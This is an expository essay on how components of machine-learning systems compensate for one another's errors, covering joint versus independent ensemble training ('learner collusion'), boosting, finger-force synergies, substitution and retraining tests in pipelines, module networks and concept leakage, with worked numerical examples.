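The squared error of the average output equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. If two members output 13 and 7 when the target is 10, this gives 0 = 9 − 9. If they output 14 and 8, the average is 11, the members' squared errors are 16 and 4, and the result is 1 = 10 − 9. The spread is the amount of individual error that averaging removes, which is all of it in the first case and nine tenths in the second.

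A large spread can occur even when every member computes its part correctly, because the formula compares each member with the whole target. If one member correctly supplied the tens and another the units, the formula would count two large errors that cancel, just as scoring the 40 and the 7 separately does.

The same idea works for other losses if we define the spread, or diversity, as the mean individual loss minus the ensemble's loss. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability it gives the right class. If two members give that class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.204. Their average probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693, so the diversity is 0.511.

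### Independent and joint training

An engineer can train the members of an ensemble independently, each on its own loss, or jointly, on the loss of their average. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that joint training does worse, even though it optimizes the average, which is what the engineer will use. They compared the two methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using eight ensemble designs. Independent training was more accurate with every design, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. For example, an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks, a standard image classifier, got 68.10% of test images right after independent training and 62.74% after joint training.

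To study the cases in between, they used a weighted objective:

L_β = (1 − β) × mean individual loss + β × ensemble loss.

Setting β to 0 trains the members independently, and setting it to 1 trains them jointly. On two smaller image datasets, test accuracy was lowest at β = 1, where the members were also poor classifiers individually. Intermediate values sometimes did best, for example giving the lowest test loss with small convolutional networks.

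Their explanation is "learner collusion", in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. They reasoned that collusion should leave three signs, and looked for them in ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks trained on four tabular datasets with numerical targets.

The first sign is a spread that is too large relative to the ensemble's error. The spread stayed fairly low for most values of β, then rose steeply as β approached 1, often to far above the ensemble's squared error.

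Collusion should also leave constant biases in the members. For each member, Jeffares and colleagues calculated

b_j = average over the examples of (f_j − f̄),

and subtracted it from all of that member's predictions. These constants sum to zero, so the ensemble's predictions stay the same. The paper proves that no other constants with this property leave a smaller spread. After joint training, the subtraction typically removed about half of the spread.

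The third sign is that the members depend on one another. When Jeffares and colleagues dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random during testing, the error rose sharply for ensembles with β close to 1 and changed little for the others. The pair 13 and 7 shows why, since dropping either member raises the squared error from 0 to 9.

They also measured the generalisation gap, the test loss minus the training loss, and found that it was much larger after joint training on the smaller image sets. They concluded that collusion can lower the training loss without creating useful diversity, so the ensemble does worse on new data.

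### Whether the loss rewards collusion

The word "collusion" suggests that the members' shifts bring some gain. To see whether they do, we can substitute the decomposition into the weighted objective:

L_β = ensemble loss + (1 − β) × spread.

The objective penalises spread when β is below 1, and neither penalises nor rewards it when β = 1. If the target is 10 and two members output 10 + c and 10 − c, the objective is (1 − β)c². With β = 0.9 and c = 3, it is 0.9. With β = 1 it is zero for every c, so outputs of 13 and 7 score the same as 10 and 10, or as 1,010 and −990. A larger c lowers the objective only when β is above 1. The objective then has no lower limit, which is why Jeffares and colleagues advise against such values.

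As with the two outputs that had to sum to 47, the joint loss depends only on the combined output, so offsets that sum to zero don't change it. If the predictions were free numbers that started at 14 and 8, training would lower both by 1 and stop at 13 and 7, leaving their initial difference of 6 unchanged.

The illustration in the paper's Appendix F supports this weaker reading. Each prediction is a shared value f plus an adjustment c_j, and every set of adjustments whose mean is y − f minimises the joint loss. (The printed expansion lacks a factor of 2 in one term, but the conclusion is correct once the factor is restored.) The appendix calls this "exactly learner collusion", but if f = y, setting every c_j to zero also minimises the loss. The joint loss therefore permits cancelling offsets but is no lower with them than without them.

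The main text makes the stronger claim that the diversity term gives training a second objective, which members can easily satisfy by inflating their spread. Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, object that a larger spread can't lower the joint loss. If the members spread out while their average stays the same, the mean individual loss rises by exactly as much as the diversity. The objection is correct, but it doesn't explain why the spread grew so much in the experiments.

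The members may have drifted apart partly because the joint loss, unlike an individual loss, does not pull each one back towards the target. Some differences are inevitable, since members start with different weights and training examples arrive in random batches. Even when members receive equal signals at their outputs, their predictions change by different amounts, because each member passes the signal back through its own weights. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (2026), which concerns error-correcting codes, points out that exact copies receive identical gradients under any objective that treats the members alike. They therefore stay identical unless the engineer perturbs their starting weights.

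Jeffares and colleagues offer a further clue. For squared error, they show that training with an intermediate β is equivalent to training each member independently on a shifted target,

y − α(f̄ − y), where β = 1 − 1/(1 + α)².

With β = 0.75, α is 1. If the target is 10 and the average is 11, each member's effective target is 9. With β = 0.99, α is 9 and each member's effective target is 1. These effective targets move further from the true target as β approaches 1, the same region where the spread surged.

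### Whether the offsets cause the poor results

Constant offsets can't explain the generalisation gap. If one member always adds 3 and another always subtracts 3, the shifts cancel on new inputs too. Subtracting the constants halves the spread but leaves every ensemble prediction unchanged, so it can't improve test accuracy. Any harm to the average has to come from offsets that vary with the input and may stop cancelling on new data, or from some other effect of joint training.

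Two of Jeffares and colleagues' results also count against blaming the spread itself. On a dataset about Facebook posts, the spread rose as usual but the test error hardly changed. They suggest that a single feature contained nearly all the useful information, so real diversity would not have helped either. In another experiment, they dropped random members during joint training to prevent collusion. The spread fell, but the ensemble did not improve. They attribute this to each member having seen less of the data and become weaker, which is plausible, but it means the experiment didn't isolate the effect of collusion.

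In *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause for classifiers whose probabilities the system averages. The joint loss weights each member's correction by its "responsibility", its share of the total probability that the members give to the right answer. If two members give the right answer probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, their responsibilities are also 0.98 and 0.02, so the member that most needs correcting gets almost no training on that example. Independent training would give each a weight of one half.

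Their remedy is to add a little individual loss. Giving the individual loss a weight of 0.1 (β = 0.9 in the notation used here) raises the second member's weight from 0.02 to 0.068. They tried this on ensembles of small add-on networks that share a frozen language model. After purely joint training, one of eight members had a responsibility below 0.01 on 75% of the test questions. Adding individual loss lowered the ensemble loss on new questions for all four language models they tried.

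They compared six weights with one of these models, and purely joint training ended with the highest ensemble loss, even on the training data. Joint training is supposed to minimise that loss, so we wouldn't expect this result if members had found an easy way to lower it. Jeffares and colleagues also report that their jointly trained ensembles made slower progress on the training data.

Starvation of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't occur when the system averages numerical predictions. Every member then receives the same signal, yet the spread still rose sharply in the regression experiments. Members also receive the same signal when the system averages scores, the numbers that a classifier later turns into probabilities, and Jeffares and colleagues found joint training poor there too.

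Joint training can also succeed. Özdogan and colleagues trained a network to identify speech sounds from magnetic recordings of a listener's brain. The network processed each recording in a group separately, and the loss compared only the average of its scores with the right answer. With 100 recordings of the same sound, the average was right 64.1% of the time, with each of the 39 sounds weighted equally. Training on single recordings and averaging the probabilities afterwards gave 11.3%. Joint training was best in six of seven settings. In the seventh, where a person imagined saying digits, it scored 41.8% against 52.6%.

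This shows that a loss on the average isn't harmful in itself, but the "members" here are recordings that pass through one shared network. If the network adds a constant to one recording's score, it adds the same constant to all the others, so the constants can't cancel. Sharing weights therefore rules out the simplest form of collusion, which separate networks can develop freely. The predictions for single recordings were also more extreme and had less reliable confidence levels, which would matter to anyone using them without averaging.

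Later work has been more cautious about collusion. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) says that joint training can lead to it in some cases. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) studied nearly 600 classification ensembles and found that encouraging diversity often harmed ensembles of large networks, while discouraging it was often harmless. Someone building such an ensemble therefore has little reason to preserve its spread, but she can't assume that a large spread caused its errors.

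### Boosting

In boosting, later learners correct earlier ones by design. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes it as training learners in sequence so that each compensates for the errors of the earlier ones. In the common version for numerical targets, the engineer trains a first learner on the target and freezes it, then trains a second on the residual (the target minus the first learner's output) and adds the two outputs.

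In boosting, if the target is 47 and the first learner outputs 60, the second learner should output the residual, −13. If it outputs −10, it is wrong by 3. The first learner's surplus of 13 is an error under its own loss, as with the estimator that an engineer trained alone and then froze, so this is error compensation by design. The engineer who chose boosting expected early learners to be inaccurate, so the error is a hidden defect only for someone who takes the first learner out and uses it alone.

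Joint training also gives each member a kind of target. *Self-Error Adjustment* (2025) defines a member's "complementary prediction" as the output that would bring the ensemble's error to zero if the other members stayed as they are. If two members are averaged and the ensemble's target is 10, the complementary prediction to 13 is 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Likewise, 13 is the complementary prediction to 7, so each member's target changes whenever the other member's output does. In boosting, the first learner no longer changes once the second starts to train, so the second has a fixed target that an engineer can test it against.

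The order also affects how to interpret the results of dropping a member. Without the second learner, the system outputs 60, a poor estimate of 47. Without the first, it outputs −13, which was never meant to estimate 47. A large loss after dropping an early learner is therefore not evidence of collusion.

### Fingers that make up for one another

Researchers who study human movement often treat compensation between parts as a sign of skill. Suppose someone presses on two force sensors, one finger on each, and tries to keep the total force at 10 newtons. In three attempts the fingers press with 6 and 4 newtons, then 4 and 6, then 5 and 5, so the total stays at 10 even though the force from each finger varies.

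Uncontrolled-manifold analysis measures this. The uncontrolled manifold is the set of all combinations that give the same value of the task variable, which is the total force here. The name comes from the hypothesis that the nervous system can leave variation within this set alone, because it doesn't affect the task. The analysis has three steps:

- Find the average attempt, which is (5, 5), and each attempt's deviation from it. The deviations are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0).
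- Split each deviation into a part along the manifold, which leaves the total unchanged, and a part at right angles to it, which alters the total. In this case all of the deviation lies along the manifold.
- Average the squared lengths of the parts. The variance along the manifold, V_UCM, is (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 4/3, and the variance at right angles to it, V_ORT, is 0.

De, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of performance in a hierarchical system during isometric force production*, combine the two variances, each divided by its number of dimensions, into an index:

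ΔV = (V_UCM − V_ORT) / (V_UCM + V_ORT).

For the three attempts above, ΔV is 1. If the fingers had pressed 6 and 6, then 4 and 4, then 5 and 5, each finger would have varied just as much, but the total would have ranged from 8 to 12 and ΔV would be −1. A positive ΔV means that the fingers tend to offset each other's variations, which is called a synergy.

Kimura, Yokozawa and Ozaki (2021), in *Clarifying the Biomechanical Concept of Coordination*, explain why movement scientists value such an arrangement. The body has many more joints and muscles than most tasks require. One school regards the surplus as redundancy that the nervous system has to eliminate, while Mark Latash and colleagues call it abundance. In their view, the nervous system allows many combinations, and when one joint introduces an error, others compensate to protect the result. The surplus therefore helps a person cope with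 unexpected disturbances.

De and colleagues tested where the compensation comes from. Fourteen people pressed with two fingers of each hand while a screen showed the total force, the force of each hand, or both. A synergy appeared only for the forces that people could see. When they saw each hand's force but not the total, the total still stayed within limits because the targets for each hand were small, but the hands didn't offset each other's variations. A positive index is therefore different from accuracy, and in this task it depended on information about the result.

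### Why the verdicts differ

The spread of an ensemble resembles V_UCM, since both measure differences between elements that leave their combined output unchanged. For the three finger presses, V_UCM is twice the average spread, but only because V_UCM sums over the fingers while the spread averages over them. If the fingers pressed 6 and 4 on every attempt, however, the spread would still be 1, while V_UCM would be zero because the presses didn't vary between attempts.

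An ensemble's spread, averaged over many examples, is the mean square of its members' constant biases plus the variation around them. Suppose two members output 13 and 7 on one example and 15 and 5 on another, and both targets are 10. The spreads are 9 and 25, with a mean of 17. Constant biases of +4 and −4 account for 16 of this, and the remaining 1 comes from the kind of variation that uncontrolled-manifold analysis counts. In jointly trained ensembles, about half of the apparent diversity was constant bias rather than covariation.

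Fingers, unlike ensemble members, can also be adjusted to make up for a change in one another. If one finger's force weakens from 6 to 5, the person can see the total fall and press harder with the other. Ensemble members have no such feedback when they make predictions, so if the first member's output falls from 13 to 12, the second still outputs 7 and the average drops from 10 to 9.5. The fingers' covariation protects the total against disturbance. Cancelling biases make an ensemble more vulnerable to the loss of a member than it would be if each member output 10.

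The standards differ too. Neither finger was required to press with 5 newtons, so pressing with 6 is not an error. Each ensemble member should predict the target, so 13 is a bad prediction when the target is 10. If an engineer had specified only the ensemble's average, she would have no more reason to call the prediction of 13 an error than the force of 6 newtons.

Movement scientists also have to choose a specification. Bennett, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Affordances for throwing*, warn that the result depends on which task variable the researcher picks. Two studies of dart throwing measured the position of the hand in different ways. One found no synergy at any point in the throw, and the other found a synergy only late in the throw. The same can happen with the fingers in our example. If they are holding a tray level, the task variable is the difference between their forces. The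 presses that had an index of 1 now have an index of −1, and they count as bad coordination because they tilt the tray.

### Removing the offset from both sides

These comparisons suggest testing parallel components by removing the offset from both sides and checking whether the system loses information it needs.

The first step is to subtract a constant from each member's output, choosing constants that sum to zero so that the combined output doesn't change. The investigator calculates the constants on one set of examples and checks the members' individual errors on another. If those errors fall, that part of the offset was a removable bias. For example, if two members always output 13 and 7 when the target is 10, subtracting 3 and −3 makes both accurate. The original members were in error if each was meant to predict the target.

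An offset can be removable without being an error. In the earlier example of the jam jar, one component outputs the gross weight of 60 grams and the other deducts 13 for the glass. If every jar weighs 13 grams, the components could output 47 and 0 instead, and the final answer would be the same. But a display that shows the first component's output as the gross weight would then be wrong. When judging whether an offset can be removed without loss, we therefore have to count losses to anyone who reads a component separately.

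Now suppose that two jars each contain 47 grams of jam, but the glass weighs 13 grams in one and 20 in the other. The gross weights are 60 and 67 grams, and the deductions are 13 and 20, so no single constant removes the offset from both jars. If the first component only weighs the jar and has no information about the type of glass, it can't make the deduction itself. The offset depends on information that only the second component has, so the two components are dividing the labour.

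Two members that see the same input may still need to offset each other, because their design limits what each can compute. Lin and colleagues give an example with points on a square. Every point in one quarter has the label 1, every point in the diagonally opposite quarter has the label 0, and points in the other two quarters have either label with equal probability. Each member is a simple model that can only draw one straight boundary. No single model of this kind fits the data, but an average of two can, if one splits the square by horizontal position and the other by vertical position. The average is certain and correct where the two models agree. In the other two quarters, one outputs 1 and the other 0, so the average is 0.5, which is the correct probability there.

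In the coin-toss quarters, each model is far too confident, and their errors have opposite signs. But each outputs 1 on exactly half the square, so its constant bias is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. To remove the offset, both models would have to output 0.5 in those two quarters, which their design doesn't allow.

When an offset varies with the input, the investigator can retrain the system with a small penalty on spread, by setting β slightly below 1, and see whether the ensemble's loss rises. In Lin and colleagues' example, purely joint training left 9 of 24 ensembles of eight models stuck in a bad arrangement after a long run, while a weight of 0.01 on the individual loss led all 24 to the right one. But the purely joint runs that reached the right arrangement had a loss of 0.362 on new data, compared with 0.376 for the 0.01 weight and 0.425 to 0.475 for weights of 0.1 or more.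 Pushing the models towards individual accuracy made their average worse, as we would expect if their disagreement carried information.

The language-model ensembles gave the opposite result. Adding a loss for each individual member improved their averaged output, which suggests that any disagreement it removed wasn't helping. But retraining is weaker evidence than subtracting constants, because it changes how well the members learn as well as how far apart they are. An ensemble may improve because a member that had received too little training signal has now learned more, even if the old offset was harmless.

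## Replacing one part of a chain and retraining the rest

In a chain, unlike in an ensemble, each component works on the previous one's output, so a later component can come to depend on the peculiarities of an earlier one. An investigator can reveal this dependence by replacing the earlier component's output with a better one and seeing how the final answer changes.

In the temperature network, correcting the estimator's 23 to 20 makes the final output wrong, because the reader still subtracts 3. If the investigator then retrains the reader on correct temperatures, it stops subtracting 3, and the network outputs 20 again.

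The full test has four steps:

- Measure the system's loss as it stands.
- Replace the component's output with a better one, leave everything else alone, and measure again. The replacement can be the true value, a person's correction, or the output of an improved component.
- Retrain the later components on the replacement and measure a third time.
- As a control, retrain the later components for just as long on the original output. Without this step, a gain from extra training could look like a gain from the replacement.

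If the loss falls as soon as the investigator replaces the component, its error was reaching the final answer. If the loss doesn't change, the later components may ignore this output, or they may already get the right value from elsewhere, such as a second sensor. A weakness further along the chain may also block the improvement.

If the loss rises after the replacement and retraining removes the increase, this suggests a code mismatch, in which the later components were processing the new output as if it were the old one. The test shows that the later components depend on the offset, but a reference specification is still needed to tell whether this is error compensation or a shared code.

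A code mismatch alone can't explain a loss that remains after retraining. If the new output determines the old one, as 20 determines 23, a sufficiently flexible reader could convert the new output into the old one and then process it as before. So either the new output lacks information that the old one carried, or the reader's design, data or training prevents it from making the conversion.

### A captioning system that people corrected by hand

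Investigators often want to know what a better component would achieve before anyone has built it. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) had people supply the outputs that a better component would produce. They studied a system that captioned photographs using three separately trained components. A detector listed words that seemed to fit the photograph and scored each one. A language model, which had no access to the photograph, turned the list into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compared the captions with the photograph and chose one.

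Workers on a crowdsourcing site corrected each component's outputs for 1,000 photographs. They added words to the detector's lists and removed others, removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. Nushi and colleagues fed the corrections back into the system, ran the later components on them, and asked workers to rate the new captions.

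Before any correction, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. This rose to 68.0% with the detector corrected, 59.3% with the language model corrected, and 73.6% with the reranker corrected. The designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker.

The reranker wasn't necessarily the worst component. It comes last, so no later component can spoil a correction to it, and a worker who picks the best of ten captions is doing almost the same job as one who rates the result. Correcting the language model helped little because most captions with bad language had other faults too. With all three components corrected, 86.9% of the captions were satisfactory. This gain of 29.1 percentage points is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, 27.5. Nushi and colleagues recommend testing such combinations because correcting one of two neighbouring components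 can achieve nothing unless the other is corrected too.

Some corrections made the captions worse. The share of satisfactory captions was 69.1% when workers corrected only the objects in the detector's lists and 68.0% when they also corrected the activities, though a difference of 11 captions in 1,000 could be chance. Individual cases show the harm more clearly. One photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system's caption described a teddy bear on top of a computer. After workers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, though there was no person in the picture. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, meaning that a better component output can lead to a worse final result. They explain that the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses a low probability, so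 it produced a caption about a person instead.

The correction removed "computer" and also raised the scores of all the remaining words to 1, including "glasses", which had scored only 0.63. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, suspect that the greater emphasis on the glasses caused the damage. An investigator could check this by deleting "computer" and leaving the other scores unchanged. Nobody retrained the later components, so we don't know whether the damage would have lasted after retraining. Training on corrected lists might have stopped the language model from adding people who weren't in the photograph, but because the model never sees the photograph, it may always assign a low probability to bears in glasses.

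The detector's low score for "glasses" had hidden a weakness in the language model. This was luck, since the components were trained separately. In other systems, training may teach one part to compensate for another. Kästner and colleagues note that a reranker trained on the outputs of the earlier parts could learn to rank captions that mention people lower.

Kästner and colleagues compare the captioning system with a program that calculates taxes. If the program works out deductions from a wrong income, we blame the part that calculated the income, because we know what each part should produce from its input. Correcting the income might expose a fault in the deductions, but that fault was already there. The parts of the captioning system have no such specifications. The system once described a blender on top of a cake when there was no blender. The detector had listed a blender with a score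 of only 0.57, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. We could blame any of the three. Designers can learn from substitution how much they would gain by improving each part, which is usually what they need to know to spend a budget, but not which part is at fault.

### Improvements that survive retraining and still do harm

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) added the retraining step. They call an improvement self-defeating if a component gets better by its own test but a later component gets worse, even after engineers retrain all the later components to suit the change.

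To explain how this can happen, they divide the later component's loss into parts. Let L be the loss of the reader that training actually produced, and L* the lowest loss that any system could achieve. Let L_v be the lowest loss that any reader could achieve from the earlier component's output, and L_H the lowest that a reader of the chosen design could achieve from it. Then

L − L* = (L_v − L*) + (L_H − L_v) + (L − L_H).

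The first bracket is the upstream error, which comes from information missing in the earlier component's output. The second is the approximation error, which comes from the reader's limited design. The third is the estimation error, which comes from limited training data and imperfect training. If the system gets worse, at least one of the three must have grown.

The approximation error can grow even when the new output is much closer to the truth. Suppose an estimator outputs twice the temperature, and the reader can only multiply by a constant. On days of 10 and 20 degrees, the estimator outputs 20 and 40, and the reader halves these to get the exact temperatures. An engineer replaces the estimator with one that is 1 degree too high, so it outputs 11 and 21. No single factor turns these into 10 and 20. With the best factor, about 0.943, the retrained reader outputs 10.37 and 19.80. With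 a perfect estimator, a factor of 1 would give the exact temperatures.

Making the estimator more accurate can therefore make the system worse, even though a perfectly accurate estimator would make it better. The estimator's loss measures only how far its output is from the truth, but the system's loss also depends on whether the reader can undo the remaining error. This reader could easily undo the old error, which was large, but it cannot undo the new one, even though it is small.

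Estimation error grows when the later component must be more complicated to use the improved output and there is too little training data to fit it accurately. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a later component trained on only six examples. Upstream error can grow when the earlier component's score rewards something that the later component doesn't need. For example, a component that gets better at telling dogs from cats may start to represent all dogs alike, so a later component can no longer identify breeds.

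### Two earlier components with opposite mistakes

When two earlier components feed the same later component, the best version of one depends on the other. Wu and colleagues therefore split the upstream error again, into two parts. The compatibility error is the additional loss from pairing the first component with the actual second component instead of the best possible second component for it. The other part is the loss that would remain even with that best possible second component.

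Suppose four of ten photographs show cats. One detector reports a cat in all four, and wrongly in three others. A second detector reports a cat in the same four, and wrongly in two photographs that the first got right. A third component, the reader, reports a cat only when both detectors do, so it gets all ten right. An engineer then replaces the first detector with one that makes a single mistake, reporting a cat in a photograph that the second detector also gets wrong. The reader now gets that photograph wrong too. Retraining the reader can't fix this, because it receives the same pair of signals for that photograph as for the four real cats.

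The first detector now makes one mistake instead of three, but the system makes one instead of none. The whole increase is compatibility error, because the system would make no mistakes if the second detector got this photograph right. If each detector is supposed to recognise cats, the original system was compensating for errors in both.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers whose errors are anti-correlated, so they tend not to occur together. They write that the improved classifier makes no errors. This can't be literally true, because they also state that all three models have the same target, and the last model could then copy the improved one and be right every time. The improvement has to be partial for the example to work. In a second example, the improved classifier makes exactly the same predictions as the other one, so the last model loses information that only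 the old version supplied.

Compatibility error suggests a further measurement. An investigator who still finds a loss after retraining the reader can also retrain or replace the other earlier component. If the loss then disappears, the two earlier components depended on each other's mistakes.

### Better disparities and worse car detection

Wu and colleagues also tested a system of the kind used in self-driving cars. Two cameras photograph the same scene, and the first component estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the two images. A fixed formula converts disparity to distance, and later components use the resulting three-dimensional points to detect cars and pedestrians.

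Two versions of the first component were trained, one to reduce errors in distance and the other to reduce errors in disparity. The second did better on the chosen test, with an average disparity error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. But a car detector called P-RCNN did better when trained on the first version's output, with an average precision of 39.91 instead of 38.75. With perfect disparities, its average precision was 68.06.

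The reason is that distance equals a constant divided by disparity, so the same error in disparity causes a much larger error in distance for distant objects. If the constant is 400, disparities of 40 and 10 correspond to distances of 10 and 40 metres. If both disparities are estimated one unit too low, at 39 and 9, the near object's estimated distance is about a quarter of a metre too large and the far one's is more than 4 metres too large. The second version was more accurate than the first within 20 metres, with an error of 1.21 against 1.32, but less accurate beyond that, with 1.20 against about 1.1. Most cars in the data were fairly far away.

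So the average disparity error fell because the estimates improved at points that mattered little for detecting cars, while they got worse at points that mattered more. Perfect disparities helped so much because they are right at every distance. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch between the two scores, which increased the upstream error. They don't claim that one component had been cancelling another's mistakes, so a loss that survives retraining is not in itself evidence of error compensation. The drop is only about one point, though it was similar with a second car detector.

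Pedestrian detection failed for another reason. Wu and colleagues scored it only within 20 metres, where the second version was more accurate, yet P-RCNN's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. They suspected that the detector was learning pedestrians' shapes poorly from distant examples, whose points were now noisier, so they removed from the training data all pedestrians more than 20 metres away. The second version then scored 34.20 and the first 30.53, so the information had been there but the detector had not used it. The original system still scored slightly higher, at 34.42, when trained on all the examples. A different detector's score did rise overall, from 43.02 in the original system to 46.14.

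These results are a reason to try more than one replacement. Replacing a component's output with the correct answers shows how much the system could gain from a perfect component, but nobody is likely to build one. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the human corrections, to imitate a better but imperfect component. An investigator could apply a quarter of the corrections, then half, then all, and retrain the later components each time. If the loss rises before it falls, small improvements to the component may make the system worse.

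### Modules that do not do what their names say

The components so far have had jobs that someone could state, and most were trained separately. Some designers instead name the parts of a network in advance but train them together on the final answer. In a neural module network, a program determines which modules run and in what order. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", the *find* module should mark all the dogs in a photograph, and the *filter* module should keep only the black ones. A *count* module then counts each group, and the sentence is true if the two numbers match.

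Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether the modules did these jobs. They marked the correct output of every module for 536 examples and compared it with the module's actual output. The most accurate of their module networks answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11 out of a perfect 1. The highest score possible with the available image regions was 0.89.

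In that network, *count* received the image features as well as the output of the modules before it. It could therefore do part of their work, and training on the final answer did little to make *find* and *filter* do it. In one example, *find* gave meaningless values to most regions, but *count* still produced the right number. With a simpler *count* that only adds up the values it receives, the modules' score rose to 0.28 and accuracy fell to 68.4%. Training *find* and *filter* on labelled regions beforehand, hiding the rest of the sentence from each module, and using another restricted *count* raised the score to 0.47, with an accuracy of 68.7%.

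In other cases, the modules did useful work that didn't match their names. Subramanian and colleagues describe a network in which *find*, applied to "dogs", marked only the black dogs, because it had taken over the job of *filter*. Another *find* module, applied to "llamas", marked none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and none of them was eating. Both outputs are correct if we take *find* to mean "find what the whole phrase describes".

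This renaming is useful only if the new name predicts what the module will do on examples the investigator hasn't yet seen. Otherwise she could excuse any output by inventing a description to fit it. For instance, the llama module should mark the llamas that are eating, but mark every llama when the question is only how many there are. A module that passes such tests is misnamed and does a different share of the work than its original name suggests. No simple name fits a module whose values are meaningless. Some modules fail at their jobs. Even the most faithful network scored 0.71 at finding dogs but 0.05 at finding safety pins.

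Replacing the output of *find* with a correct marking of all the dogs would help to separate these cases. If *filter* still works, it would remove the dogs that aren't black and the count would be right. If *filter* no longer does anything, the count would include every dog, and retraining *filter* should correct it. If *count* relies on the image, the replacement would hardly change its answer.

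A misnamed module misleads anyone who reads or reuses its output under that name. It is less clear whether it also harms the network's answers. In the photograph experiments, Subramanian and colleagues did not find that networks with more faithful modules coped better with new kinds of sentence, and the least faithful network tended to do best. In a text experiment, they trained a network on questions about maximum values and tested it on questions about minimum ones. Training the modules directly raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. That training also gave the network extra information, so the gain may not come only from making the modules match their names.

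### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model also has intermediate outputs that are named in advance. To identify a bird, for example, it might first score concepts such as grey wings or a hooked beak, then predict the species from those scores alone. This design has a built-in substitution test, because a user can inspect the scores and replace a wrong one with the true value.

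*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that the effect of replacing predicted concepts with true ones depends on what the second stage was trained on. The version whose second stage was trained on true concepts did best when the user replaced all ten predicted concepts, but slightly worse than the others when the user replaced none. The other versions trained the second stage on predicted concepts. In one of these, where the loss gave little weight to concept accuracy, substituting the true concepts slightly increased the error. Every version received the same true concepts, so the differences after full substitution come from how each second stage uses them, which is the pattern of a code mismatch.

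Retraining may not fix a second problem. Suppose two species of gull both have grey wings, and the model scores "grey wings" at 0.6 for one and 0.9 for the other. Both scores are correct if any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, but the second stage can use the difference between them to tell the species apart. A user who replaces both scores with 1 removes that difference. If grey wings were the only concept and the two species were equally common, even an ideally retrained second stage would be right only half the time.

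Researchers call this extra information concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines its size as

Λ = max(ACC_f − ACC_optimal, 0),

where ACC_f is the model's accuracy with its own concept scores and ACC_optimal is the accuracy of the best possible predictor from the true concepts. For the gulls, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The definition matches the last stage of the substitution test, since it gives the accuracy that a user would still lose after substituting every true concept and retraining the second stage perfectly. It does not apply to a model that has an intentional second path from the image to the answer, because such a model can legitimately do better than the concepts allow.

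*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two other measures. The first compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the final label with how much its true value reveals. The second makes the same comparison for what two concepts reveal about each other. On the first measure, the ordinary design scored 0.052 and a probabilistic design 0.108. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that the label depends on the named concepts.

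Researchers disagree about whether to remove the extra information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises it during training. The resulting models became more accurate each time a user substituted another group of true concepts, as they should if the concepts mean what their names suggest. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless, and even useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it is for the two species of gull, which no listed concept separates. On this view, the problem is the way a user makes the substitution. Some designs give each concept a long list of numbers computed from the image, and a substitution swaps one list for another without erasing the extra information. A user can then correct "grey wings" and the model can still tell the gulls apart. But this works only if the network keeps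 the information about each concept separate, so that the swap changes only that concept.

Whether the score of 0.6 is wrong depends on what it is specified to be. If it is a yes-or-no answer, it is correct. If it is the probability that a plainly grey wing is grey, it is too low. If it is a signal to the second stage, it is correct, but the name "grey wings" describes only part of the information it carries. Once the designers invite users to type in true values, the score is specified to be what its name describes, and a model that gets worse when users do so has failed to meet that specification. If nobody will ever read or replace the scores, the same leakage is a code that the two stages share, and the name is an incomplete description of it.

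### Correct answers with wrong steps

Skipping these tests because the final answer is right assumes that the steps were right too. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out when this inference is valid. In their method, a language model answers several simple questions, a rule combines its answers into an answer to a harder question, and the result serves as training data.

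Let ρ be the proportion of combined answers that are wrong, ε the proportion with at least one wrong step, and ξ the proportion that would be wrong even if every step were right. Correcting the steps can change the combined answer only if at least one step was wrong, so

|ρ − ξ| ≤ ε.

If the rule always works, ξ is zero. If a wrong step also always changes the combined answer, which Shin and colleagues describe as errors not being masked, then ρ = ε and a correct answer guarantees correct steps. Each step is then right at least as often as the final answer, so a system that is right 95% of the time can't contain a step that is right only 90% of the time.

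Masking invalidates both inferences. Suppose one step should turn −3 into 3, and the next squares the result. If the first step leaves −3 unchanged, the answer is still 9. When the rule always works, a wrong step either makes the answer wrong or leaves it right, so ε = ρ + m, where m is the proportion of answers that are right despite a wrong step.

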